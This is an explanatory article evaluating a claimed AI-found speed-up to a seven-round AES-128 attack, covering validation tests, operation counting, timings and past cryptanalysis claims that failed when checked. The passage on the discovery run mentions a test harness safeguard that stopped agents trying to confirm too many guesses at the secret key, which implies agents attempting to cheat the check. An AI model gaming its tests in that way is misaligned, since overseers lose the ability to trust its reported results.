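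An appendix describes a test that is closer to the real attack. Nasr and Carlini generated 2^36 genuine table entries for seven-round AES-128 and looked up 2^34 genuine wrong guesses in them. None of the 2^70 comparisons gave a match, so the fingerprint very probably has close to 70 effective bits or more. The attack needs 91 bits, but a fingerprint with only 85 would almost certainly have passed this test too, so the case for the bits beyond about 70 rests on extrapolation.

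### A complete run on a toy AES

The tests described so far cover only the fingerprint. To check whether all the stages work together, Nasr and Carlini ran the complete attack on a toy version of AES. The toy version has seven rounds and an S-box with the same kind of rule, but its blocks have four 6-bit cells instead of 16 bytes, and its key has only 24 bits. Trying all 17 million keys takes much less work than running the attack, whose table has about 71 billion entries, so the run is useful only as a check on the method.

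Building the table took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores. The program stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses an entry but sometimes reports one that isn't there. The attack then recovered all eight random keys it was tried on, using at most three batches of 4,096 messages for each. Six of the 14 batches contained no suitable pair of messages and, as expected, gave false matches but no key.

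The attack got a false match on 4.60% of its guesses, against a prediction of 4.59%. This agreement is little evidence about the fingerprint, because the prediction comes from the Bloom filter, which wrongly reports 2.3% of absent entries as present and is queried twice per guess. Almost any fingerprint would have produced about the same figure, provided wrong guesses seldom landed on real entries.

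In a larger, more useful experiment in the appendix, Nasr and Carlini attacked 50 random keys and recovered all of them, giving the program only messages and their encryptions. They also stored the exact fingerprints instead of using a Bloom filter, and measured the true rate of accidental matches. About one in 5,700 lookups matched by accident, and later stages of the attack rejected all of these matches. The number of possible fingerprints alone would predict about one in 16,000. Most of the difference arises because the fingerprint's bits are uneven, which the full-size estimate of 7.79 bits per byte already takes into account.

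The toy run is the only test in which the program builds the whole table and also finds a suitable pair of messages without help. It would reveal a missing stage, or two stages that don't fit together. It can't reveal a problem that appears only with 8-bit cells or a much larger table. It also couldn't have exposed the defect in the ratio fingerprint, which Nasr and Carlini left out because it has only 24 bits in the toy cipher, too few to be usable.

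### Planted keys in seven-round AES

For the real cipher, Nasr and Carlini used a planted-key test that skips the two stages that are too large for anyone to run. Their program computes only the table entry that should match and hides it among about 16.8 million decoys, instead of building the full table. It then uses the secret key to construct a suitable pair of messages, instead of searching 2^105 encrypted messages for one. From then on, they say, the program works only with what an attacker would see.

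The program recovered the full 128-bit key in all 50 trials, each with a new random key, and confirmed it by encrypting a message. If the method failed on more than about 6% of keys, 50 successes in a row would be unlikely. The test is therefore strong evidence that the right guess produces a match in real AES and that the remaining steps recover the whole key from that match.

The test adds almost no evidence about wrong guesses. The program made 1,664,100 lookups against 16.8 million decoys, or about 2^45 comparisons, and found no false matches. Even a fingerprint with only 50 effective bits would probably have produced none in that many comparisons.

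Nasr and Carlini argue that both shortcuts are safe. The full table would contain the right entry by construction, and the search for a suitable pair is unchanged from the 2013 attack, so it can't introduce a new error. This is a good reason to trust the comparison between the two attacks, but a weaker reason to believe that either would succeed. Both are supposed to recover the key about 63% of the time, because the data should contain one suitable pair on average and sometimes contain none. That figure depends on a probability model that nobody can test at full size.

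The one failure that the theory predicts also never occurred in the test. The attack misses the key when a certain internal byte is zero, which happens about once in 256 cases. Fifty trials had an 82% chance of including no such case.

The part of the paper titled "End-to-end attack verification for full AES" describes a test that covers seven rounds and skips two stages. The text makes this clear, but a reader who saw only the title would expect a complete attack on the ten-round cipher.

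### What the Lean theorem covers

The formal proof shows that a list of 255 bytes chosen uniformly at random matches one of N stored fingerprints with probability at most N × 2^-200. With the attack's 2^88 lookups and 2^89 stored fingerprints, the expected number of false matches would be at most 2^-23, or practically none.

But the theorem is about the full 32-byte fingerprint, and the attack stores only 13 bytes. With 13 bytes, Nasr and Carlini expect a false match in about one lookup in 4,096, or about 2^76 false matches in all. The theorem implies only a weak limit for the shortened version. At most 2^152 full fingerprints can begin with the same 13 bytes, so the theorem guarantees only 200 − 152 = 48 effective bits in the stored part, far below the 91 that the attack needs.

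The theorem also assumes that the lists are random. It doesn't show that a wrong guess in AES produces a random list, and the evidence for that is still the trial of 2^32 guesses. Nasr and Carlini explain both limits and say that they could not prove the property they needed. The theorem does rule out a structural flaw in the full fingerprint, such as a large family of lists that all share one value.

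Readers can easily credit the proof with more than this. In the paper's overview, Nasr and Carlini say they have proved in Lean that invalid keys will be rejected with high probability, but they don't state the proof's two limits until 27 pages later. A blog walkthrough, *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, wrongly describes the theorem as a check of the Möbius bridge itself. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that Lean proofs can help with attacks like this one, but that they depend heavily on how the theorem is formulated, and judging that often takes a human expert.

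| Claim | Test and result | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The right guess produces a match and leads to the key | Algebraic proof, and 50 of 50 planted keys in seven-round AES | The program skipped the full table and the search for a pair |
| Unrelated lists rarely share a fingerprint | 3 billion random lists, as predicted up to about seven bytes | Six of the 13 stored bytes, and lists from AES itself |
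| Wrong guesses give random-looking fingerprints | All 2^32 values of four key bytes, with one match | One key for each fingerprint, and errors at one end of the cipher only |
| Genuine wrong guesses rarely match genuine table entries | No match in 2^70 comparisons | The attack needs a rate of about 2^-91 |
| All the stages work together | 8 of 8 keys, then 50 of 50, on a toy AES | Behaviour at full size |
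| The fingerprint has no hidden structural flaw | Lean theorem | The 13-byte version, and the assumption that lists are random |

The toy run complements the planted-key test by carrying out the two stages that test skips. The evidence is weakest for the rate of accidental matches, because none of the tests gets within 20 bits of it.

An error there would probably slow the attack without making it fail. The right guess would still match, but the attacker would have more false matches to reject. For a variant of the attack that needs less data but more time, Nasr and Carlini calculate how much more work is needed without the assumption about match rates. They lengthen the fingerprint until a simple count predicts no false matches, which raises the work by about half, from 2^96.3 to 2^96.9. This variant still depends on wrong guesses giving random-looking lists, as the 2013 attack does.

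### Who did the checking

Nasr and Carlini are experienced security researchers but not cryptographers. They spent roughly ten times as many hours validating the attack as the model had spent on the core idea, but only about four times as much calendar time.

Neither ratio accurately measures how hard the attack is to check. According to Anthropic, the researchers' hours include preparing the paper and learning the cryptography, so specialists could presumably have been faster. The model's hours cover only the core idea. It then refined the attack for several more days and produced about a billion tokens of output in total. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have produced the paper about ten times faster if a program could check attacks of this kind without running them.

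The model came up with the bridge, the optimisations and the arguments that the attack is correct. Nasr and Carlini designed the numerical checks and asked a language model to carry them out. But if the model got a detail of the attack wrong, it could easily repeat the mistake in the test, and the test would then agree with the attack despite the error.

Some of the tests are much better protected against this than others. A recovered key can be checked by decrypting real messages, no matter who wrote the program. The count of coincidences among random lists is reliable only if the counting code is correct. In the planted-key test, the program holds the secret key from the start, so a bug that leaked the key into a later stage would also produce 50 successes out of 50. The 50-key run on the toy cipher avoids this problem. For the other tests, readers have to inspect the code, which Nasr and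 Carlini have published.

Their disclosure of the defect in the ratio fingerprint, including its size and cause, also counts in their favour, because they had already replaced that fingerprint and could have left the defect out. A language model that produced only agreeable results would not have found the defect.

The model also checked its own work during the search, to a much lower standard. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview's Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) describes the run in which the idea first appeared. Earlier agents had left a shared board of findings, where a result counted as validated once it passed checks on three random keys. A method that works on only 80% of keys would pass such a check about half the time. The test program had a stricter safeguard against cheating. It stopped any agent that tried to confirm more than 16 guesses at the secret key.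 At least one agent corrected an error in its instructions, which gave the complexity of an older type of seven-round attack as 2^69 when it is about 2^120.

This document is of limited use as evidence because the model rewrote the original transcript for clarity and summarised the programs it had run and their output. Anthropic says the rewrite preserves every action, but a reader can't check a summary of an experiment the way they could check the code and data.

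Six specialists commented on an early draft of the paper: Orr Dunkelman, Patrick Derbez, Jérémy Jean, Eyal Ronen, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir. They are extremely well qualified. Derbez and Jean co-wrote the 2013 attack, and Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir wrote the 2010 attack on which it builds. They would probably have caught an obvious error in the bridge. But Nasr and Carlini only thank them for comments, without saying what the comments were or whether any of the six checked the false-match estimate or ran the code. Their comments on an early draft also don't show that they vouch for the final version.

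### Review since July

Most early public commentators considered the result real but modest. Green called it an interesting small step, and added that an analysis on paper may or may not give a faster attack once someone works out every detail. In his experience, models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. Aumasson found the result noteworthy because new findings about AES are rare. He also agreed with Nasr and Carlini that cryptographers should describe their attack techniques more formally and uniformly. Neither he nor Green reports having checked the attack in detail.

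As a comparison with human work, Aumasson notes that earlier in 2026 he asked language models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from Eurocrypt, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them. These flaws did not necessarily make the results false. Still, a model's unchecked argument should not be held to a standard that published papers are only assumed to meet.

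The most relevant outside work is *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a preprint server, on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. The paper also starts from the fact that the S-box takes reciprocals. It uses the cross-ratio, a quantity calculated from four values that stays the same under Möbius transformations, to compare lists more efficiently in the same 2013 attack on seven-round AES-128, and reports savings in time and memory.

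This supports the central idea of Anthropic's attack, that the reciprocal rule in the S-box makes the 2013 attack more efficient. The support would be stronger if the two groups worked independently. The date suggests they did, since a paper with three new techniques would be hard to write in a day. But the abstract doesn't mention Anthropic's paper or explain how the work began, and Anthropic had shown its result to some academics before publishing it.

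Bao and colleagues don't corroborate the rest of the claim. Their abstract gives no figures for the savings, so it can't confirm a factor of 200 or 800. Their matching method could be right even if Anthropic's 13-byte fingerprint produced far more false matches than expected.

*An improved attack on 7-round AES* notes that broad independent review "has only just begun", and no outside group seems to have published a rerun of the tests since. The eight-key test on the toy cipher would be a good place to start because it takes only about an hour and a half on 32 processor cores with a little over 128 gigabytes of memory.

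## How much faster the AES attack is

An attack can find the right key and still be a smaller improvement than announced. Anthropic said the seven-round AES attack was 200 to 800 times faster, "depending on the exact techniques used to measure the runtime", but both numbers come from counting operations on paper. Nasr and Carlini also timed parts of the attack. Based on those timings, the speed-up would be about 360 or about 115 times, depending on which version of the earlier attack is used for comparison.

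### Counting in table lookups

This attack mostly performs operations other than encryption, such as computing fingerprints, and there is no standard way to convert that work into encryptions. Nasr and Carlini follow the convention implicit in the 2013 paper. They count reads from small tables such as the S-box and treat 160 reads as one encryption, because AES-128 applies the S-box to 16 bytes in each of its ten rounds.

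This convention leaves out a lot. It doesn't count mixing the bytes or deriving the round keys, although a real processor spends time on both. But it counts 16 S-box lookups separately, even though many processors can do all 16 with a single vector instruction, which applies one operation to many values at once. Reading a 40-byte row counts the same as reading one byte. Rearranging the 256 bits of the canonical fingerprint takes up to 63 shift-and-mask operations, and the convention counts none of them. It also doesn't count searching the attacker's main table, even though the table has about 2^89 entries and most of it would be very far from any processor.

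Some of these choices cancel out when the attacks are compared. Gstir and Schläffer (2013), in *Fast Software Encryption Attacks on AES*, count 200 lookups per encryption instead of 160 because they include deriving the round keys. Using 200 here would lower the estimates for both attacks by 20% and leave the speed-up unchanged. The speed-up would change only if a lookup took less time in one attack than in the other, or if one attack did more of the uncounted work.

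### From 2^99 to 2^89.3

The 2013 attack runs its innermost loop 2^96 times. Each pass takes 1,280 lookups, equivalent to eight encryptions, so the total is 2^96 × 2^3 = 2^99 encryptions. The new attack doesn't guess one of the key bytes in this loop, so it needs only 2^88 passes. This 256-fold reduction is the most reliable figure in the paper because it doesn't depend on how lookups are converted into encryptions.

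The new attack would take 2^91 encryptions if each pass still took 1,280 lookups, but the fingerprint needs extra work. In its simplest form, the program combines every pair of the 255 values in a list for each of 13 powers, which takes about 2^19 operations per pass. This raises the total to 2^99.7 encryptions, about 1.6 times as many as in the old attack. The central idea is correct, but the new attack is not faster than the old one without further optimisation.

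One optimisation recovers most of the saving by using algebra to turn the sums over pairs into sums over single values, so the program handles 255 values instead of 32,385 pairs. A pass then takes about 1,690 lookups, and the estimated total is 2^91.4. Three more changes lower the estimate to 2^89.3.

| Version | Passes | Lookups per pass | Estimated encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 2^96 | 1,280 | 2^99 |
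| New attack, simplest fingerprint | 2^88 | About 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
| With sums over single values | 2^88 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| Also reusing work between similar guesses | 2^88 | 973 | 2^90.6 |
| Also caching partial decryptions | 2^88 | 540 | 2^89.75 |
| Also using the canonical fingerprint | 2^88 | 395 | 2^89.3 |

Nasr and Carlini recommend 2^91.4 to any reader "who distrusts the finer bookkeeping". Up to that point, the old and new attacks do a similar amount of work per pass, so almost all of the saving comes from making fewer passes. The last two bits come from cached results, reused S-box outputs and operations on wide rows of data, for which the counting convention is least precise. Whether fetching a stored value takes less work than recomputing it depends on the machine.

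All these estimates, including the cautious one, cover only the search and not the work of building the table. This hardly matters for the 2013 attack, where building the table takes about 2% as long as searching. In the new attack, the search is so much faster that building the table becomes a large part of the total work. Nasr and Carlini estimate that building the table takes 2^88.7 for the final version and note that this is less than the search. Adding the two gives about 2^90, which lowers the calculated speed-up from about 840 to about 500.

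Without the optimisation of reusing work between similar table entries, each entry takes about 5,500 lookups and the whole table takes about 2^93 encryptions, more than the search itself. So 2^91.4 is a safe figure only if the reader accepts that optimisation or doesn't count building the table. Nasr and Carlini ran the optimisation on real table entries and timed it, which is good reason to accept it.

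### Which version of the old attack

The announced range comes from comparing an optimised new attack with the 2013 attack as published. Some of the optimisations, such as reusing work between similar guesses, don't depend on the new fingerprint and would speed up the old attack too. If both attacks use them, the calculated speed-up falls from 2^9.72, or about 840, to 2^8, or 256. The remaining factor of 3.3 comes from careful programming.

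Press reports left out this distinction. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack "achieves a 200- to 800-fold speedup by removing a guessing step". Removing a step that tries 256 values can save at most a factor of 256, so most of that range must come from something else.

Researchers normally compare a new attack with the best published one. This shows how far the record has moved, but not how much the new idea contributes. It also favours whoever publishes last, because nobody goes back to optimise the old attack. Gstir and Schläffer warn that when two attacks are close in speed, more work on the slower one may reverse the result.

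### What the timings add

Nasr and Carlini programmed both attacks and timed how long each took, on the same machine, to make one table entry and to test one guess of the outer key bytes. In the old attack, testing a guess includes trying all 256 values of the extra byte. They then multiplied these times by the number of entries and guesses that each full attack needs.

| | New attack | 2013 attack, same optimisations | 2013 attack as published |
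|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cycles per table entry | 376 | 287 | 11,493 |
| Processor cycles per guess | 649 | 117,141 | 371,236 |
| Estimated cycles for the full attack | 2^98.0 | 2^104.84 | 2^106.50 |
| Speed-up of the new attack, counted | | 2^8 = 256 | 2^9.72, about 840 |
| Speed-up of the new attack, from timings | | 2^6.84, about 115 | 2^8.50, about 360 |

The calculation for the old attack multiplies by 2^80 table entries, although elsewhere the paper gives 2^88 as the number needed with this much data. Correcting the figure would add only about 3% to the total for the published version.

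The timed speed-ups are a little over one bit lower than the counted ones. Nasr and Carlini give two reasons, but the second can't explain a lower result. The first is that the program they timed lacks the cache, so it makes 1,538 lookups per guess instead of 388. The second is that their fingerprint takes 0.42 cycles per lookup, compared with 0.95 in the published loop. Faster lookups would make the new attack's timed speed-up higher than the counted one.

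The table seems to be the missing part of the explanation. With 1,538 lookups per guess, the counted speed-up over the published attack would be about 213 times. In the timings, the search alone is 572 times faster because the new program's lookups are so quick. Including the time to build the table reduces the speed-up to about 360 times.

The paper's main text contains a related slip. It divides 649 cycles by 395 lookups to get about 1.6 cycles per lookup, but the 649 cycles belong to the program that makes 1,538 lookups. Neither slip changes the estimated totals, but both are easy to miss. Aumasson expects language models to find errors in the complexity estimates of published attacks, and calculations like these are a natural place to look.

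The timings are also too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The researchers alternated runs of the search programs so that changes in the processor's clock speed would affect both. The new program was 277 times faster than the optimised old one, with a range of 224 to 341, whereas the cycle counts in the table give a ratio of only 180. Using 277 would raise the overall speed-up from 115 to about 175. The estimate of 2^89.3 depends on a search that uses the cache, and nobody has timed one.

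The number of encryptions equivalent to the new attack's 2^98 cycles depends on how fast each encryption runs. In ordinary software, the attack equals 2^90.4 encryptions, close to the counted figure. On a processor with built-in AES instructions, it equals 2^95.5, because those instructions make encryption about 35 times faster but don't speed up the attack. At these timings, the supercomputer LineShine would need about 470,000 years to run the attack, instead of the 5,200 years that 2^89 encryptions would take at hardware speed.

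On the toy cipher, where both attacks can run to the end, the speed-up depends on how much of the table-building time is counted. The new attack makes 64 times fewer table lookups than the optimised old one, but once the tables are built, it recovers a key only 18 times faster, in 38 seconds instead of 680. If the time to build each table is divided among the 50 test keys, the speed-up is about 10. For a single key, the new attack is slower, at about 28 minutes compared with 25, because its table takes 27 minutes to build and the old one's takes 14. These ratios don't apply to AES, where the search is a much larger part of the work.

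### Earlier attacks that people timed

Human cryptanalysts have had the same problem with much smaller speed-ups. The biclique attack on full AES-128 still tries every key, but shares some of the computation between related keys. By count, a simplified version takes 2^126.89 encryptions, and brute force takes about 2.2 times as many. Bogdanov, Kavun and colleagues built this version on programmable chips in *Better than Brute-Force Optimized Hardware Architecture for Efficient Biclique Attacks on AES-128*. Each chip tested 945 million keys a second, compared with 526 million for brute force, a speed-up of 1.8. Gstir and Schläffer found it only 17% faster than brute force in software on a processor with AES instructions. The method and the count were the same in both cases, but most of the gain disappeared on the processor because it was already very fast at plain encryption.

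Counting operations can also understate a speed-up. In *Partial Sums Meet FFT*, Dunkelman, Ghosh and colleagues improved an attack on six-round AES from 2^52 S-box lookups to 2^46.4 additions, which is a factor of about 50 if an addition takes as long as a lookup. Because additions and lookups are hard to compare, they ran the new attack and two older ones on rented Amazon servers. The new attack took 48 minutes and cost $5, while the older ones took 3,120 and 4,859 minutes and cost $418 and $497, so the new one was 65 times faster than one and about 100 times faster than the other. They also calculated that the attack with the published figure of 2^52 needs only about 2^51.3, and they used the lower number when comparing it with their own, though few people would have noticed if they had kept the higher one.

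### Is the speed-up real?

On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green wrote that it isn't clear how "real" the AES speed-up is, because it comes from an analysis on paper.

The timings make it unlikely that the whole gain is an artefact of counting lookups. Both pieces exist as working programs, the researchers checked their output bit by bit, and the new attack was faster in every unit they tried.

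But the full-size estimate is multiplied up from timings of at most 2^26 operations (about 67 million), on the assumption that the last guess takes as long as the first. The timings for a guess also include computing the fingerprint but not looking it up in a table of 2^89 entries. Wiener (2003), in *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks*, showed that many attacks need more hardware or time than their number of processor steps suggests once the wiring between processors and a large memory is included.

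Table accesses would slow down both attacks. The old attack makes about 2^96 lookups in its main table. The new one first writes 2^89 entries, then makes 2^89 lookups, two for each guess. If these accesses took nearly all the time, the new attack would be about 64 times faster. Green's doubt about the size of the speed-up is therefore reasonable, but the search should still be much faster because it makes fewer passes.

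### The data still costs more

Both attacks need 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which would take roughly 20 trillion years to transfer at a terabyte a second, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*. The key holder must also encrypt them, which is 64 times the old attack's work of 2^99. If the key holder's and the attacker's encryptions counted equally, the new attack would reduce the total by about 1.5%.

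The time estimates for the main attack leave out sorting the encrypted messages, which the attacker has to do to find pairs that fit a certain pattern. For another version of the attack, Nasr and Carlini allow about 30 operations per message to look for ten such patterns. The main attack looks for one. If that takes three operations per message, sorting 2^105 messages takes as long as about 2^99.3 encryptions in both the old attack and the new one. The new attack would then be less than twice as fast overall as the old one.

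Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that data remains the bottleneck. They write that the main attack is no improvement by a common measure, the largest of an attack's data, time and memory requirements. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2012) presented the older attack in similar terms, as keeping all three below a stated limit.

Nasr and Carlini's other version, the balanced variant, does better by this measure. It uses 480 tables instead of one, each for a different placement of the pattern, so a given pair of messages has 480 chances to match. It needs 2^96.1 plaintexts, 2^96.3 encryptions and 2^96.1 blocks of memory. The balanced version of the 2013 attack needs 2^97 plaintexts, 2^99 encryptions and 2^98 blocks. The largest of the three figures falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

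This number is much smaller than 200 or 800, but more informative. It is still a counted figure, and nobody has run the enumeration of the 480 tables. The time includes building the tables and sorting the data. The researchers also calculated the time for the same 480 tables with the old attack's entries and got 2^99.2, slightly worse than the old balanced version. So the extra tables don't help on their own, and the improvement comes from the new fingerprints.

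### Reporting a speed-up

A fair report of a speed-up names the older attack and any optimisations it received, explains what counts as an operation, and says whether anyone timed the attack. It also includes the slowest step, even if the new work doesn't change it. For the main AES attack, that might read: "Scaled-up timings of small parts suggest that the new attack takes about 115 times fewer processor cycles than the 2013 attack with the same optimisations, and about 360 times fewer than the 2013 attack as published. These figures leave out collecting and sorting the 2^105 chosen plaintexts that both attacks need, which would take longer than the rest of the new attack."

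## Earlier attack claims by people that failed when checked

People have published attacks they could not run, and some of these later turned out not to work. Others worked but needed far more computation than originally calculated. These failures are a fair standard for AI claims because they show what mistakes experts make and how long other experts take to notice. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since famous failures are not a random sample of published attacks.

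### The XSL attack on AES

In April 2002, less than five months after NIST published the AES standard, Courtois and Pieprzyk (2002), in *Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers with Overdefined Systems of Equations*, described an attack called XSL that they thought might break AES with 256-bit keys. Like Mythos Preview's seven-round attack, XSL starts from the fact that the AES S-box takes reciprocals. If x goes into the reciprocal step and y comes out, then xy = 1 unless x is zero, which gives simple equations between the bits of x and y. They used this to write all of AES-128 as 8,000 equations in 1,600 unknown bits, where no term multiplies more than two unknowns. Solving the equations gives the key.

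Nobody knows a fast way to solve large systems of this kind in general. XSL treats each product of unknowns as a new unknown, which makes the equations linear. A computer can solve linear equations easily if there are about as many independent equations as unknowns. At first there are far too few, so the attacker makes more by multiplying the existing ones by selected terms. This also creates new unknowns, but Courtois and Pieprzyk expected that there would eventually be enough equations. A setting called P controls how many terms the attacker may multiply together.

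For AES with 256-bit keys, the final system would have about 2^125 unknowns, so nobody could build or solve it. The estimates came from counting equations and unknowns on paper, backed by simulations on a toy cipher.

Courtois and Pieprzyk called the attack heuristic and warned in the abstract that if P had to rise by 2, the attack on AES would be slower than trying every key. By the time they presented a revised version at the Asiacrypt conference in December 2002, their estimate for AES with 256-bit keys was 2^298, far worse than brute force. The revised version still seemed to break Serpent with 256-bit keys in 2^210 operations. For AES-128, they suggested that a variant based on work by Sean Murphy and Matthew Robshaw might take 2^87, "if this attack worked as well as expected".

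These estimates assumed that every equation was independent, and they left almost no margin for redundant ones. In the 2^87 estimate, the number of equations is only 1.01 times the number needed, so the attack fails at that setting if slightly more than 1% of them are redundant. The attacker would then have to raise P, which greatly increases the work. For Serpent, raising P from 5 to 6 multiplies the estimated work by about 2^39. The paper also mentions early simulations in which the attack worked for many rounds and then failed.

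Some experts were sceptical from the start. In October 2002 the cryptographer Don Coppersmith pointed out a limit on how many useful equations the attack's last stage could produce. In a note on their preprint, Courtois and Pieprzyk replied that they had not yet seen "any serious argument against XSL".

In December 2005, three years and eight months after the preprint, Cid and Leurent's *An Analysis of the XSL Algorithm* went through the Asiacrypt version step by step and found that, as written, it never uses the S-box equations. XSL only allows products of terms from different S-boxes, but using an S-box's own equations requires products of terms from the same S-box. The S-box is the only nonlinear part of AES, and without its equations, too few remain to determine the key, even if P is raised.

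The natural repair is to allow the missing products. Cid and Leurent proved that the repaired method is essentially an older method, called XL, applied to a much larger system. They estimated that it would take at least 2^492 operations to break AES-128, compared with 2^128 for brute force. Applying XL directly to the original 8,000 equations would take at least 2^488, so the repaired method was slightly worse than the one XSL was supposed to improve on.

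They also found that the original count included some equations more than once. For example, multiplying equation A by equation B gives the same result as multiplying B by A. After correcting other parts of the count but still assuming that all the equations were independent, they estimated 2^238 for AES-128. The true figure would probably be much higher.

Cid and Leurent concluded that XSL in its published form was unlikely to solve the AES equations efficiently. They analysed equations between single bits, whereas the 2^87 estimate used equations between whole bytes, so their paper doesn't directly refute that estimate. It also doesn't rule out other attacks based on equations.

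The analysis took so long partly because the attack had several versions, each open to interpretation. Even small examples were difficult to run because the systems grew so quickly. Cid and Leurent had to write a more precise description of XSL before they could find out what was wrong with it.

### Small versions of AES for testing attacks

The XSL simulations used a toy cipher. Cid, Murphy and Robshaw (2005) noted in *Small Scale Variants of the AES* that its equations were very different from the ones AES would produce, so success on the toy was weak evidence about AES. In February 2005 they published a family of small ciphers that keep the AES design. Simplified versions of AES already existed for teaching, but this family lets researchers change one feature at a time.

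Each member has between 1 and 10 rounds and arranges its data in a grid with 1, 2 or 4 rows and 1, 2 or 4 columns, with 4 or 8 bits in each cell. The full AES-128 is the largest member, apart from a detail of the last round that doesn't affect how hard the equations are to solve. Nasr and Carlini ran their complete attack in 2026 on a toy AES that follows the same approach.

Cid and colleagues then tried to solve the equations for the smallest ciphers with standard algebra software on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. Their results cast doubt on the method used to estimate how much computation XSL would need, although they did not test XSL itself.

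| Small cipher | Unknowns | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rounds, one 4-bit cell | 100 | 200 | Solved in 24 seconds |
| 3 rounds, one 8-bit cell | 104 | 208 | Ran out of memory |
| 4 rounds, two 4-bit cells | 136 | 272 | Solved in about 8 hours |
| 2 rounds, four 4-bit cells | 128 | 256 | Ran out of memory |

The top two systems are almost the same size, as are the bottom two, but the software solved only one in each pair. For the bottom two, the researchers used a slower method that needs less memory. They attributed the four-cell failure to how that cipher mixes its cells, which is closer to how AES does it. They weren't sure why the 8-bit cell was so much harder. Counting equations and unknowns was a poor guide to difficulty even for these tiny ciphers, and the XSL estimates relied on such counts for vastly larger systems.

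### Schnorr's claim to have broken RSA

RSA is a widely used encryption and signature system. Its public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor this number into those primes can work out the private key. In early March 2021 the mathematician Claus Peter Schnorr posted a preprint claiming a much faster factoring method. A July version, *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected* (Schnorr, 2021), put the work at 4.2 billion arithmetic operations for a 400-bit number and 84 billion for an 800-bit number, and concluded, "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem."

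At a billion operations a second, Schnorr's 84 billion operations would take 84 seconds. The largest RSA number anyone had factored by then had 829 bits, according to *Integer Factorization via Tensor Network Schnorr's Sieving* (2024), and factoring it took about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many processors. If the claim had been true, Schnorr could have proved it by factoring one of the public RSA challenge numbers. Readers of Schneier on Security's *No, RSA Is Not Broken* (2021), posted on 5 March, pointed out that no such factorisation had appeared.

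The method starts with a list of small primes and looks for relations, which are equations that link products of these primes through the number to be factored. Combining enough relations, roughly as many as there are primes on the list, gives the factors. The best existing methods also work this way and spend most of their time looking for relations. Schnorr proposed finding them by searching for short vectors in a lattice.

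No one could test the preprint of 1 March, because it needed lattice searches in dimensions too high for any known technique. The version of 3 March needed searches only in dimension 48 for a 400-bit number, which ordinary software can handle. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, wrote a short program to test it and published the code and results as *SchnorrGate*.

| Size of the number | Relations found in 1,000 trials |
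|---|---|
| 10 bits | 353 |
| 20 bits | 65 |
| 40 bits | 0 |
| 400 bits | 0 |

Finding no relations at 400 bits is not conclusive by itself. If 0.3% of trials succeeded, 1,000 trials would still find nothing about 5% of the time, and about 16,000 trials would produce the 47 or so relations needed. The results at smaller sizes are much stronger evidence against the claim. Between 10 and 20 bits, the success rate fell by a factor of about 5.4. If it kept falling by that factor every 10 bits, finding a single relation for a 400-bit number would take about 10^29 trials. This extrapolation is crude, but the claim would fail even if the estimate were too high by many orders of magnitude.

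Ducas warned that the results assume his program has no mistakes. The tests at small sizes also help with this concern. If the program had found nothing at any size, it might have been broken, but it found hundreds of relations at small sizes, where they should be common in theory.

The likely cause is well known. A trial succeeds only if a certain number is a product of small primes, and such numbers become rarer as numbers grow. About four in five numbers below 2^10 are products of the 47 smallest primes, compared with about one in eight below 2^20 and about one in 4,000 below 2^40. The numbers that Schnorr's method tests grow with the number to be factored. *Quantum and Classical Combinatorial Optimizations Applied to Lattice-Based Factorization* (2023) gives the same reason for rejecting the hope that the method could factor commercially important numbers.

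In his talk *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices* on 20 May 2021, Ducas (2021) examined the general idea rather than the new preprint. He found that factoring a 100-bit number would need a lattice of dimension 50 or more just to match the quadratic sieve, a method from 1981, on the steps outside the lattice search. Schnorr had claimed that dimension 48 was enough for 400 bits. Ducas called the approach "a deep and brilliant idea" that doesn't seem to work, and said nobody had a solid analysis of its average running time.

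The slides from that talk link to the test, so the test was published within 11 weeks of the preprint and probably much sooner. Schnorr still repeated the claim in July. He had published the basic idea in 1991 and announced a fast factoring method based on it in 2009. Other researchers still work on the approach, and the first version of *Integer Factorization via Tensor Network Schnorr’s Sieving* reported factoring numbers of up to 100 bits.

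### Chen's quantum algorithm for lattice problems

On 10 April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, a preprint describing a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors. NIST's main new standard for quantum-resistant encryption relies on a version of this problem. Chen's algorithm did not cover the settings used in practice, but a fast one for nearby settings would have cast serious doubt on the security of those settings.

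The algorithm needs a large, reliable quantum computer, so nobody could run it, and the only practical check was to read the argument. An ordinary computer can simulate only very small cases, because each additional quantum bit roughly doubles the work.

Eight days later, Chen added a note to say that Step 9 of the algorithm contained an error Chen didn't know how to fix, and that the main claim no longer held. Chen thanked Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, who had independently found the error that day, and left the rest of the paper online, hoping that some of its techniques would be useful elsewhere.

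Readers refuted Chen's claim more than 150 times faster than they refuted XSL. Surely one reason was that many specialists put aside other work to read the paper. But the form of the claim probably mattered as much. Chen wrote a proof in numbered steps, each a definite statement that a reader could accept or reject. XSL rested on a count that might be roughly right, and nobody could point to a single false line until Cid and Leurent had worked out what the method did.

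A partial reading could easily have missed the error. If one of an argument's nine steps is wrong, a reader who checks four at random has a five in nine chance of missing it.

### Wrong figures in papers on working attacks

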